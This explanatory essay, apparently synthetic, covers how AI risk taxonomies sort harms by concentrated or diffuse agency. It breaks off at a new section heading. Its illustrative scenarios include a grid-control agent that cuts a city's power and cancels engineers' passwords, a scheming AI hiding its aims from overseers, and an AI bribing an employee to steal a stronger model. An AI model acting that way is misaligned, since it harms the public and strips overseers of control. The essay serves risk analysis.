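# Concentrated and diffuse agency in AI risk: single systems, malicious actors and outcomes no one intends

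## What does it mean for agency to be concentrated or diffuse?

Researchers have described many ways artificial intelligence (AI) could harm a whole society, or even end human life. These scenarios differ in who or what causes the harm. In some, a single AI system pursues a goal that nobody gave it and works around the people who try to stop it. In others, the AI does exactly what its users ask, and the users are terrorists or an invading army. In a third group, companies, governments and their automated systems each act sensibly given their own situation, but together cause a disaster that no one intended.

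These scenarios can be sorted by agency, roughly the capacity to pursue goals through action. Agency is concentrated when one system, person or organised group supplies most of the goal-directed action behind a harm. It is diffuse when the harm comes from the actions of many actors, none of whom directs the whole. The difference affects how authorities can respond, since police can end a sabotage campaign by arresting the saboteurs but may find no one to arrest after a market panic.

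### Agency as a matter of degree

An agent is something that pursues goals by choosing actions and adjusting them when obstacles appear. Traditional AI research used the word more loosely, for anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that a thermostat would qualify under that definition. Current usage is stricter, and the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI agent as able to make plans, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings (for example, by creating files or delegating work to other agents) with little or no human oversight. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, acknowledges that no definition is generally accepted.

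Much of the trouble goes away if agency comes in degrees. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. They listed four characteristics that raise a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it;
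- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions change the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it behaves as if its purpose were some particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, pick the papers, read them and write up the result. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, without needing the user to say which papers matter or giving them a chance to.

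Autonomy is related to agency, but a machine can run for months without an operator and still have little agency. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, whose actions affect only the product on the line. They conclude that these robots have no agency, but "very little" would be more consistent with their view that agency comes in degrees.

Developers can also change how much agency a system has. A chess program is goal-directed from the start, since everything it does serves winning. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a language model that has only learned the patterns of human text is not goal-directed, but it typically becomes so when developers train it further to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. Some systems are hard to classify. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out flexible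 plans over long stretches of play, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) leaves open whether it comes close to representing the long-term consequences of its moves and acting on them.

Calling an AI system an agent does not imply that it is conscious or has moral standing. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. Calling a system an agent also does not relieve its makers of responsibility. Chan and colleagues compare the makers to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

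An agent may aim at a harm or cause it as a side effect of pursuing something else, so agency does not imply malice either. A factory owner, for example, may poison a river while aiming only to sell a product. *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI risks (Critch and Russell, 2023), distinguishes people who build AI to hurt someone from people who foresee the harm and accept it for profit or influence.

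### Misalignment, misuse and structure

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means that a person or organisation deliberately uses AI to do harm or take power illegitimately. Both terms direct attention to a particular offender, either the AI system or the people using it.

In 2019 most discussion of AI risk divided harms into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division tends to pick out only the last step in the chain of causes. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the environment and incentives that push people towards risky choices. They use the outbreak of the First World War as an example. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn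 a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Structural risk comes from the incentives and relations among actors rather than from one actor's malice or error. It often takes the form of an emergent outcome, which results from the actors' interaction and which none of them intended. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Critch and Russell cite, trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people later reversed the damage. Such outcomes also complicate the common phrase "loss of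 control", which suggests that an AI takes control from humans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

### Two questions and a grid

The phrase "concentrated or diffuse agency" combines two questions that are better kept separate: how much goal-directed action drives the harm, and how many actors take that action. The answers can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

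| | One pair of hands | Many hands |
|---|---|---|
| **Little goal-directed action** | A faulty warning system reports an attack that is not happening | Simple trading programs set off one another's sales |
| **Much goal-directed action** | A scheming AI, or a terrorist | Capable firms race to release more powerful AI |

A missile warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles could start a war, but nothing in the system is working towards one. Once engineers replace the sensor, the false alarms stop. By contrast, a terrorist or a scheming AI (one that hides its aims from its overseers while it pursues them) looks for another route when someone blocks the one it was using.

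The trading programs may each follow a rule as crude as "sell if the price drops two percent". Such a rule involves hardly any agency, however many programs follow it. Firms in a race have a great deal of agency, since they plan years ahead, hire talent, lobby governments and respond to each other's moves, but no one is in charge of the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. The whole field can therefore move faster than any of its members would like.

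Both questions have answers in between, so the four cells are best read as extremes. An army under one command has thousands of soldiers but counts here as one organised group. It is often hard to tell whether a loose collection of people or machines is cohesive enough to count as a single "group agent".

### One blackout, four causes

The same damage can have very different causes. In a hypothetical case, a city of half a million people loses electricity for three days in January. Water pumps stop, hospital generators run out of fuel, and some people freeze in their homes. The setting is plausible, since *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) names energy management among the likely near-term uses for groups of AI agents.

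Perhaps the grid company has put an AI agent in charge of switching and told it to prevent overloads. The agent discovers that a line with no current never overloads, so it cuts off the city's power. When engineers close the breakers by hand, the agent opens others further up the line. Then it cancels the engineers' passwords, because restoring power keeps bringing the overloads back. This is a case of misalignment, and the blackout is a side effect of the agent's goal.

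Suppose instead that a sabotage group of six people asks an AI model to find a flaw in the grid company's control software and write code that exploits it, and the model does so. The six people intend the harm. If police catch them before they run the code, there is no blackout.

A hostile state might use the same flaw and much the same code. This is also misuse, but the attackers are now government officers working in shifts. If one refuses to take part, a colleague takes over, and the attack continues until someone with authority calls it off. Agency is still concentrated, but it lies more in the organisation than in any of its members.

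In the last version, nobody attacks anything. Several hundred owners of batteries and small power stations use automated bidders to sell their electricity on a market. Each bidder has learned that prices rise on cold evenings and that holding some power back for an hour is profitable. On the coldest evening of the year, they all hold power back at once. The market operator's reserves for such an evening are too small, and protective equipment disconnects the city to save the rest of the grid. Every bidder worked as intended, and removing any one of them beforehand would have made almost no difference. A rule limiting how much all of them could hold back might have prevented the blackout.

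The rogue agent, the saboteurs and the state all belong in the cell for high, concentrated agency. The market version belongs in the diffuse column, in the top row (low agency) if the bidders follow fixed rules and lower down if they are programs that plan ahead and anticipate their rivals.

### One model, many instances

The market story leaves out whether the several hundred bidders all run the same AI model, and the answer could change its place on the grid. A model is a program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. An instance is one running copy of it. Copying a model costs little compared with training it, so developers can spread the enormous cost of a state-of-the-art model over millions of instances, as Hammond and colleagues point out.

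AI agents can be hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030, in which a man's AI assistant offers to speed up his home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Looking at the hardware doesn't settle whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, since one conversation can move between machines and one machine can handle many conversations at once. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the physical instance (the hardware running the model) from the virtual instance (the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever that happens). Even a single conversation can switch models partway through.

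To trace a harm, it helps to know whether the copies act under common direction. Seventeen copies that carry out one plan are much more like one agent than like seventeen. The bidders have separate owners and no common plan. If they share a model, though, they also share its flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Such bidders fall somewhere between the two columns, because they have many owners but a single source of error.

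### Unipolar and multipolar worlds

A unipolar world has one dominant power, human or AI, and a multipolar world has several. Polarity describes a whole world, so it doesn't determine whether the agency behind a particular harm is concentrated or diffuse. A lone terrorist, for example, can strike in a multipolar world. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is about cases where the world is multipolar and agency is also diffuse, catastrophes for which "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause".

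It is not obvious whether a unipolar world, with one dominant AI, is safer than a multipolar one, where many AIs share power. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, supposes that each new superintelligent AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI becomes dominant, there is a ten percent chance that it will be friendly. If a large number share power, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and the draft tentatively concludes that people would do better in this second case. It concedes that a long war among the AIs could kill humans as bystanders. The argument also depends on each AI having a separate chance of sharing humanity's values. A million instances of one model would mostly share its values, so a multipolar world made up of them would carry nearly the same risk as a unipolar one.

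### The picture of one human and one machine

Early technical work on AI risk mostly imagined one AI facing one human, or humanity treated as one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that this was because the picture is simple, because almost any extinction caused by AI can be described as a system failing to do what humans wanted, and because getting a machine to do what even one person wants was already hard enough to keep researchers busy. The mathematician Norbert Wiener also wrote of a single machine in 1960, when he urged people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. But in 1951 Alan Turing had imagined several, expecting thinking machines to sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

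In 2019, Russell offered the case of one human and one machine as a model for humanity and its machines, "each construed monolithically". Four years later, he and Critch wrote that this monolithic view "is not enough". They objected that most papers on large-scale AI risk had studied only the case of a single misaligned system, when harm can also come from interactions between systems or from the misuse of systems that work as designed. They did not deny that a single misaligned system could be catastrophic.

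*ARCHES* adds a reason to think that the case of one human and one AI would not last. If someone learns to delegate safely to one powerful AI, outsiders will want a share of control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have good commercial reasons to sell copies, and rival groups will try to build their own. Solving the problem of one human and one machine would therefore tend to produce a world of many humans and many machines. Hammond and colleagues note that in such a world, AI agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still end up in conflict, because the users want different things.

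Working on the simple case first is defensible, because people with reliable AI systems might manage the rest by ordinary diplomacy. *ARCHES* mentions an encouraging precedent in which states agreed to ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. It also gives two counterexamples, the flash crash and the First World War, when military technology outpaced the commanders who had to use it. It doesn't predict whether diplomacy will be enough, but it recommends preparing for problems that involve many parties before they arise. Research has been slow to follow. In December 2025, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, found that developers had designed most safety and alignment methods with a single powerful AI in mind.

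## How have researchers sorted AI risks by who acts?

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 74 documents that list or classify AI risks. Many sort risks by the kind of harm, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, which reveals little about agency. Others sort them by cause, mostly by who acted and with what aim, but they differ on whose actions count (the maker's, the user's or the AI's) and on what it means to intend a disaster.

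### Misuse, accident and structure

Dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, an approach Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised in 2019, helped researchers identify remedies. Those who worried about misuse, such as faked videos that disrupt politics or self-navigating drones turned into bombs, discussed reviewing papers before publication to keep dangerous methods from the wrong people. Accidents were cases where a system behaved in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. For these, researchers sought technical remedies, trying to build systems whose workings people could inspect and which could cope with unfamiliar conditions.

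The structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe added can arise in two ways. First, AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state having weapons that would survive a surprise attack, for example on submarines. If AI made submarines easy to track, even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and any war that followed might not involve AI. Second, existing rivalries can shape how people use AI. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

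They called structure a perspective to use alongside the other two, so an event could be an accident and also have structural causes. Later authors made structural risk a separate category, so they had to decide how to classify accidents with structural causes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up comparable classes for technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about inventions that would probably devastate civilisation unless states governed the world very differently. Some would let a handful of malicious people cause mass destruction, as nuclear bombs would if anyone could build one at home. Others would reward powerful states for striking first. Others would give millions of people a reason to each do a little damage, which would add up to a catastrophe. And some would carry a danger that nobody suspected before trying them. Bostrom had therefore already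 separated a few malicious people from a multitude with ordinary motives. But he was classifying things that people discover and use, so an AI that acts on its own goals doesn't fit his classes well and would probably count as a hidden danger.

### Sorting by who made the AI

Critch and Russell wanted a classification with no gaps, so they borrowed the fault tree from safety engineering. An engineer drawing a fault tree starts from a failure and divides its possible causes step by step, so that the branches at each step cover every possibility. Critch and Russell start from society-wide harm in which AI plays a part, and ask five yes-or-no questions about the AI's creators. A "no" settles the type of risk, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

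1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the AI? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
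5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Invented stories illustrate the first four types. In one story about diffusion of responsibility, employers use a free program to screen out applicants who are likely to face arrest. Some of the rejected applicants turn to theft, the police use the same program to choose suspects, and each arrest raises the program's confidence in its later predictions. Another story of this type, the "Production Web", describes automated companies that come to trade mainly with each other. For "bigger than expected", a social media company generates hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks. For "worse than expected", an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about each other. For wilful indifference, a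 company learns from automated tests that it gains users when those users cause each other problems only its products can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps postponing any change.

Only the first question in the tree concerns the number of actors, and it covers only whether the makers were unified. The rest concern what the makers expected and wanted. No question concerns the AI's own goals, so a scheming AI appears only as a surprise to its makers, usually as "worse than expected". A medical program that gives wrong doses because of a coding error would fall into the same category. The tree is therefore useful for judging how much to blame a developer, but it cannot distinguish an AI that works around its overseers from one that malfunctions.

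### Sorting by who meant to kill

A later scheme, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), gives the AI a class of its own. It covers only "omnicide", an event that kills all or almost all humans. It first separates cases by whether an intent to kill lay behind the deaths, then divides those with such intent by who held it: a state, an institution such as a company, individuals, or the AI itself.

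In the unintentional case, robots win legal rights and then the vote, and become the world's main producers and consumers. Solar panels to power machines become more profitable than crops and replace them on farmland, and most people starve. In the institutional case, governments and robotics companies go to war, and one company releases a pathogen after vaccinating its own staff. In the individual case, terrorists rehearse their attack in a simulated world until it works. In the last case, an AI that runs a social media service bribes and frightens an employee of another company into stealing a more capable system for it.

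Critch and Tsimerman define intent broadly, comparing it to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. If a government means to kill only its enemies but the war kills nearly everyone, they count the whole omnicide as intentional. The unintentional class is therefore much smaller than its name suggests, because it excludes any war that kills far more people than intended.

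The scheme also deliberately excludes any disaster that most people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship. It leaves out extinction through falling birth rates as well, because Critch and Tsimerman consider sudden killing more urgent.

### Sorting by remedy or by speed

A company that develops AI has a practical reason to classify risks, since it has to decide which ones its own staff can reduce. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. It groups risks into four areas according to what might prevent them. *Risk Areas*, a web guide to the paper, gives a short definition of each:

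- misuse, in which a user instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent;
- misalignment, in which the AI does something that it knows the developer did not intend;
- mistakes, in which the AI causes harm without realising it;
- structural risks, in which no single person, organisation or AI system is at fault.

In the guide's example of a mistake, which would make a fifth version of the blackout, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line and burns it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. This differs from misalignment because the agent doesn't know it is going against its developer's wishes. The distinction is sensible because an AI that does know may hide that, and ordinary testing could then miss the problem. But investigators have to find out what a model knew in order to apply it.

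The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It expects standard safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, and describes structural risks as "a much bigger category, often with each risk requiring a bespoke approach". That division of labour is reasonable for a developer, but the developer's point of view also creates a gap. Suppose a government builds its own AI weapon and uses it to massacre a minority. The user and the developer want the same thing, so this isn't misuse as the guide defines it. The AI does what its makers intended, so it isn't misalignment or a mistake. A different decision by that one government would have prevented the massacre, so it isn't structural either. In Critch and Russell's tree, it is Type 6.

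The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which many experts wrote for governments, sorts risks into three main classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control, so an AI that gives bad medical advice shares a class with one that resists its operators. This is the scheme's most awkward feature for a study of agency, because the two cases differ so much in how far the AI acts toward a goal. The chapters on systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy.

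Other groups divide the risks differently. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI lists loss of control and accident separately, alongside misuse and systemic risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) puts "social cognition and structural risks" in one class. Terms vary even within DeepMind. In announcing its own paper, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote "accidents" where the paper has "mistakes".

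In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh sorts risks to humanity's survival by how they unfold, distinguishing decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from accumulative ones. In the second kind, smaller harms (manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption) weaken society over years, until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. Speed and agency vary independently. A single dictator can tighten control over decades, while the flash crash, which nobody planned, took minutes.

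### What the literature as a whole blames

Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from the 74 documents they reviewed. They coded the roughly 1,480 that were described in enough detail, following each original author's account of the cause. The codes record which entity caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the AI's release.

| Code | Shares in the March 2026 version |
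|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, humans 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | before release 13%, after release 62%, other 25% |

Researchers attribute intentional harm more often to humans and unintentional harm more often to AI systems, although the separate figures for entity and intent look evenly balanced. Humans who cause harm intentionally account for about 23 percent of all coded risks, and AI systems that cause it unintentionally for about 20 percent. Humans who cause harm unintentionally and AI systems that cause it intentionally each account for roughly a tenth or a little less.

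These are shares of descriptions and don't measure how likely or severe the risks are. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody outside the team has yet tested whether other people would code them the same way. The scheme has a more basic limit for questions about diffuse agency, because no code records the number of actors and "human" can mean one hacker or every government on earth. Risks that arise from humans and AI systems interacting go under "other", together with risks whose cause the original author left vague. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies matters and add that the frameworks they collected rarely analysed such interactions.

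The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* also sorts risks by subject and puts diffuse agency under two headings. Races between developers or states come under socioeconomic harms, while harms from interactions between AI systems come under AI safety and system failures. Only 7 percent of the frameworks cover such interactions.

Reported AI incidents differ somewhat from the risks described in the literature. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview* uses a language model to apply the same codes to a public database of incidents. It classifies about half of them as intentional, compared with 35 percent of the risks in the literature, and only 2 percent as arising before release. The largest group involves malicious actors, mostly fraudsters and scammers. But people report incidents voluntarily, and fraud has victims who know that something has happened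 to them. A slow decline in safety standards across an industry has no obvious date or culprit, so few people would probably report it.

This coding also counts as "intentional" any outcome that the actor expected from pursuing a goal, so a factory owner who knowingly poisons a river while making a product causes intentional harm. Critch and Russell's tree would class his counterpart in AI development as wilfully indifferent. If the poison killed everyone, Critch and Tsimerman would call the deaths unintentional, because he never meant to kill. Comparing percentages of "intentional" harm across sources requires checking which definition each source uses.

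### The Flash War

The "Flash War" story in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a good test of the schemes. Two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, both countries connect their systems to automatic retaliation that will annihilate the enemy and its allies. In the other, people monitor the reports and have public orders to retaliate just as massively if the system reports an attack. In both versions, Country A's system one day reports an attack that isn't happening, and the resulting war kills everyone.

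| Scheme | What its authors look at | Classes | Where the Flash War goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | The last step before the harm, and the pressures behind it | Misuse, accident, structure | Accident and structure |
| Bostrom | How an invention could devastate civilisation | Easy mass destruction, incentives for the powerful, incentives for the many, hidden danger | Closest to incentives for the powerful |
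| Critch and Russell | What the AI's creators expected and wanted | Types 1 to 6 | Type 6, though 1, 3 and 4 are arguable |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Who, if anyone, meant to kill | Unintentional, states, institutions, individuals, AI | States |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | What might prevent the harm | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural | Mistake if automatic, unclear if people launch |
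| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The broad source of the risk | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunction |
| Slattery and colleagues | The cause as the original author presents it | Entity, intent, timing | AI or "other", unintentional, after release |
| Kasirzadeh | How the harm develops over time | Decisive, accumulative | Decisive |

Critch accepts that the war is an accident and that a more reliable detection system would make it less likely. But he thinks it is caused just as much by the practice of answering huge threats with huge threats, the distrust between the countries, and their lack of any way to back down. It makes little difference to this process whether a machine or an officer takes the final step. His view fits that of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who allow a risk to be both accidental and structural.

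In Critch and Russell's tree, the answer depends on debatable assumptions. Country A's government clearly made its own system and expected it to matter. If the system can launch weapons, the government must also have known that it was dangerous. Whether the government intended harm is less clear, because it hoped never to use the weapons but deliberately built a machine that would annihilate an enemy under certain conditions. This is state weaponisation if conditional intent counts as intent, and wilful indifference otherwise. In the version with human officers, the AI only watches and reports, and its makers may have considered it a safety device, which suggests "worse than expected". Someone who treats the two countries' systems as one technology with no common maker would stop at the tree's first question and classify the case as diffusion of responsibility.

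The war is quicker to classify under Critch and Tsimerman's scheme. Both governments gave orders to kill, so the intent lay with states. Critch and Tsimerman classify a very similar story the same way. In it, governments program fleets of drones to respond whenever an enemy crosses a line, and each response crosses another line. Critch has thus used much the same war as an example of disaster without any single source of agency and as an example of intentional killing. The two descriptions are compatible, since each government can intend to kill without being the sole cause of the war, but they suggest different remedies. Someone who reads "intentional omnicide by states" will think of restraining governments, and may miss that each government was trying to prevent a war.

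The automatic version fits easily into DeepMind's areas as a mistake, because the system causes the deaths without knowing that its report is false. The human version is harder to place. The guide's fuller definition of a mistake requires the AI's outputs to cause the harm directly, but here officers act between the report and the deaths. The guide also reserves "structural" for harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. This war doesn't fit that definition either, because a better detector in Country A or one disobedient officer would have prevented it.

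Suppose, for illustration, that two countries are in a standoff and each has a detector with a one percent chance every year of raising a false alarm that ends in war. Over fifty years, the chance of war is 63 percent. If engineers make one detector perfect, the chance is still about 40 percent. So "mistake" seems the right label for a war that a false alarm starts, while the danger both countries lived with for fifty years looks structural. Much of the disagreement among researchers who classify AI risks arises because some have a particular event in mind and others a standing danger.

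The war is unintentional in the MIT coding, because neither country expected a policy of deterrence to lead to it, but intentional in Critch and Tsimerman's scheme, because the deaths followed from orders to kill. Under Kasirzadeh's distinction, the war is decisive because it ends quickly, although the arsenals and distrust took years to build.

### Do the classes cover everything, and do they overlap?

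A classification is exhaustive if every case fits at least one class, and its classes are mutually exclusive if no case fits more than one. It is easy to make a classification exhaustive without making it useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month.

Their own tree is exhaustive partly because Type 1 catches whatever the other types can't handle. Types 2 to 6 all depend on what "the creators" expected or wanted, which makes sense only if there is a reasonably unified group of creators. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for assuming such a group without providing for cases where none exists, and they describe Type 1 as a hedge against that problem. (Slattery and colleagues developed their causal codes from Yampolskiy's scheme, and added "other" for the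 cases that didn't fit.)

As a result, Type 1 covers the flash crash, the hiring program and the Production Web, which have little in common except that nobody was in charge. The other schemes also divide concentrated agency quite finely and leave diffuse agency as one broad category. Four of Critch and Tsimerman's five classes involve someone who meant to kill, and three of DeepMind's four areas concern a single user or system. This may be because culprits are easier to tell apart than processes, but one broad category gives little guidance on what to do about the cases in it.

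Critch and Russell's decision tree has a different problem with attackers who use someone else's AI. In their example of criminal weaponisation (Type 5), a company designs an algorithm to fly delivery drones, and criminals adapt it to carry explosives. But the tree's questions are about the AI's creators, and the company never intended to harm anyone, so the attack can't be Type 5 if one follows the questions literally. It is Type 2 if the company expected its drones to have little effect on society, and Critch and Russell list the "unexpected repurposing of a research prototype" there. It is Type 3 if the company expected a large and harmless effect, and Type 4 if it foresaw such attacks and sold the drones anyway.

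The criminals who modified the algorithm could be counted as its creators, as could anyone who retrains a model or rewrites its code. This is harder to argue for the six saboteurs in the blackout example, who only typed requests into a model that another company had built. If the company and the saboteurs both count as creators, they are hardly a unified group, which puts the case back in Type 1. Critch and Russell's suggested safeguard against weaponisation shows that they had outside attackers in mind. A developer could add a check that makes a program refuse dangerous requests, then scramble the code so that nobody can remove the check. This would not stop developers who wanted to do harm themselves. The simplest fix would be to ask the last two questions about whoever controlled the AI when it caused the harm.

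Critch and Tsimerman concede that a case may fit several of their classes, and tell readers to use the first that matches, in the order unintentional, states, institutions, individuals, AI. This makes the classes mutually exclusive, but the order strongly affects which cases fall into each. Any of the four kinds of actor may or may not have intended to kill, which leaves fifteen combinations in which at least one of them did. States come first among the four, so their class gets all eight combinations that include a state. Institutions get four of the rest, and individuals get two. The AI class gets only the combination in which the AI alone intended to kill, although the AI shares the intent in eight of the fifteen. If the order of these four were reversed, the AI class would have eight combinations and states would have one. These numbers aren't probabilities, but they show that a count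 of scenarios in each class would depend as much on the order of the list as on the danger from AI.

Critch and Tsimerman's rule is hard to apply even to their own stories. In the one about the AI that steals a more capable system, people who accept rule by AI fight a world war against people who reject it, and a large part of humanity dies before the machines kill the survivors. The soldiers certainly meant to kill, so the story stays in the AI class only because Critch and Tsimerman look there for a human intention to commit omnicide, which is a narrower test than the intent to kill with which they began. Their classes may also leave a gap. They describe "individuals" as a relatively small group and "institutions" as organised bodies, so a leaderless movement of a hundred thousand people who all want humanity dead is hard to place.

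Analysts can avoid some of these difficulties by describing each case with several attributes instead of assigning it to a single class. A 2025 paper by Chin, which the MIT AI Risk Repository summarises, describes each risk by seven attributes, including intent, entity and polarity. Slattery and colleagues' three codes work in a similar way. An analyst using such a scheme can record that a person deliberately used a company's model to cause harm without deciding whether the case belongs to the attacker or the company. Slattery and colleagues' codes would currently class both a lone attacker and an arms race as human, but adding a code for the number of independent actors could separate them.

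## How can one test where the agency lies?

Two people can agree on every detail of a disaster like the Flash War and still disagree about what caused it. Several researchers have proposed tests that make such disagreements easier to settle. Most of these tests involve judging whether the harm would still have happened if some of the actors had behaved differently or been replaced by others. Other tests are for finding out whether a single system pursues goals at all.

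### Changing one actor

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish agency from structure by asking whether much of the risk would have gone away if a single agent had behaved differently. Misuse would be much less likely if the malicious person had other motives or no access to the technology, as would an accident if the engineer were more patient or careful. A risk is structural when it would stay roughly the same whichever single agent changed.

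One can use probabilities to calculate how much removing one actor reduces the risk. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of releasing a catastrophic system over the next decade, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent. Closing one laboratory lowers it to 34 percent, a reduction of about a sixth. Now suppose one reckless laboratory has a 35 percent chance and the other four have 2.5 percent each. The total is again 41 percent, but closing the reckless laboratory lowers it to about 10 percent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set no threshold for how large the drop must be, so cases like the one-sixth reduction are open to argument.

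They discuss a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. One engineer who insisted on keeping the emergency brake enabled might have prevented the death, which suggests concentrated agency. But a replacement for any of these engineers would have worked for the same boss in the same market, and might well have made the same choice.

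### Replacing the actors

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is about processes that survive such replacements. A robust agent-agnostic process, in his definition, is one that involves several agents and tends to play out regardless of which of them carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant, which meets two conditions:

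- Robustness: if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them.
- Agent-agnosticism: people change places along the way. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route and whoever is behind tends to follow, but it matters little who does which.

Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone.

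A process can meet one condition without the other. A lone terrorist who finds a new route whenever the police block the old one is hard to stop, but his plot ends if he dies. In a human pyramid, any gymnast of the right size can take any place, but the pyramid collapses if one of them walks away.

Critch applies the idea by telling his Production Web story several times with different details. Software takes over the managers' jobs first in one version and the engineers' jobs first in another. In one version the automated companies abandon the banks for digital currencies, and in another some banks automate to keep up. Humanity loses control and dies out in every version. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which favours faster production regardless of who does it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained in an online comment (as tkgilbert) that "agent-agnostic"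 refers to cases where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the particular agents who fill them.

Retelling a story shows only that a process could be robust. One reader objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change, whereas big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. If so, which firms are in charge could matter a great deal. Better evidence would come from real replacements, such as what rivals did after a company withdrew a risky product.

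Organisations complicate this test. The hostile state's attack on the grid would continue if any officer were replaced, yet the government still commands it. One therefore has to check whether some person or body directs the whole process before calling it diffuse. A process that continues when people are replaced is also not necessarily harmful. Critch sees similar processes in organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents.

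### Counting the changes

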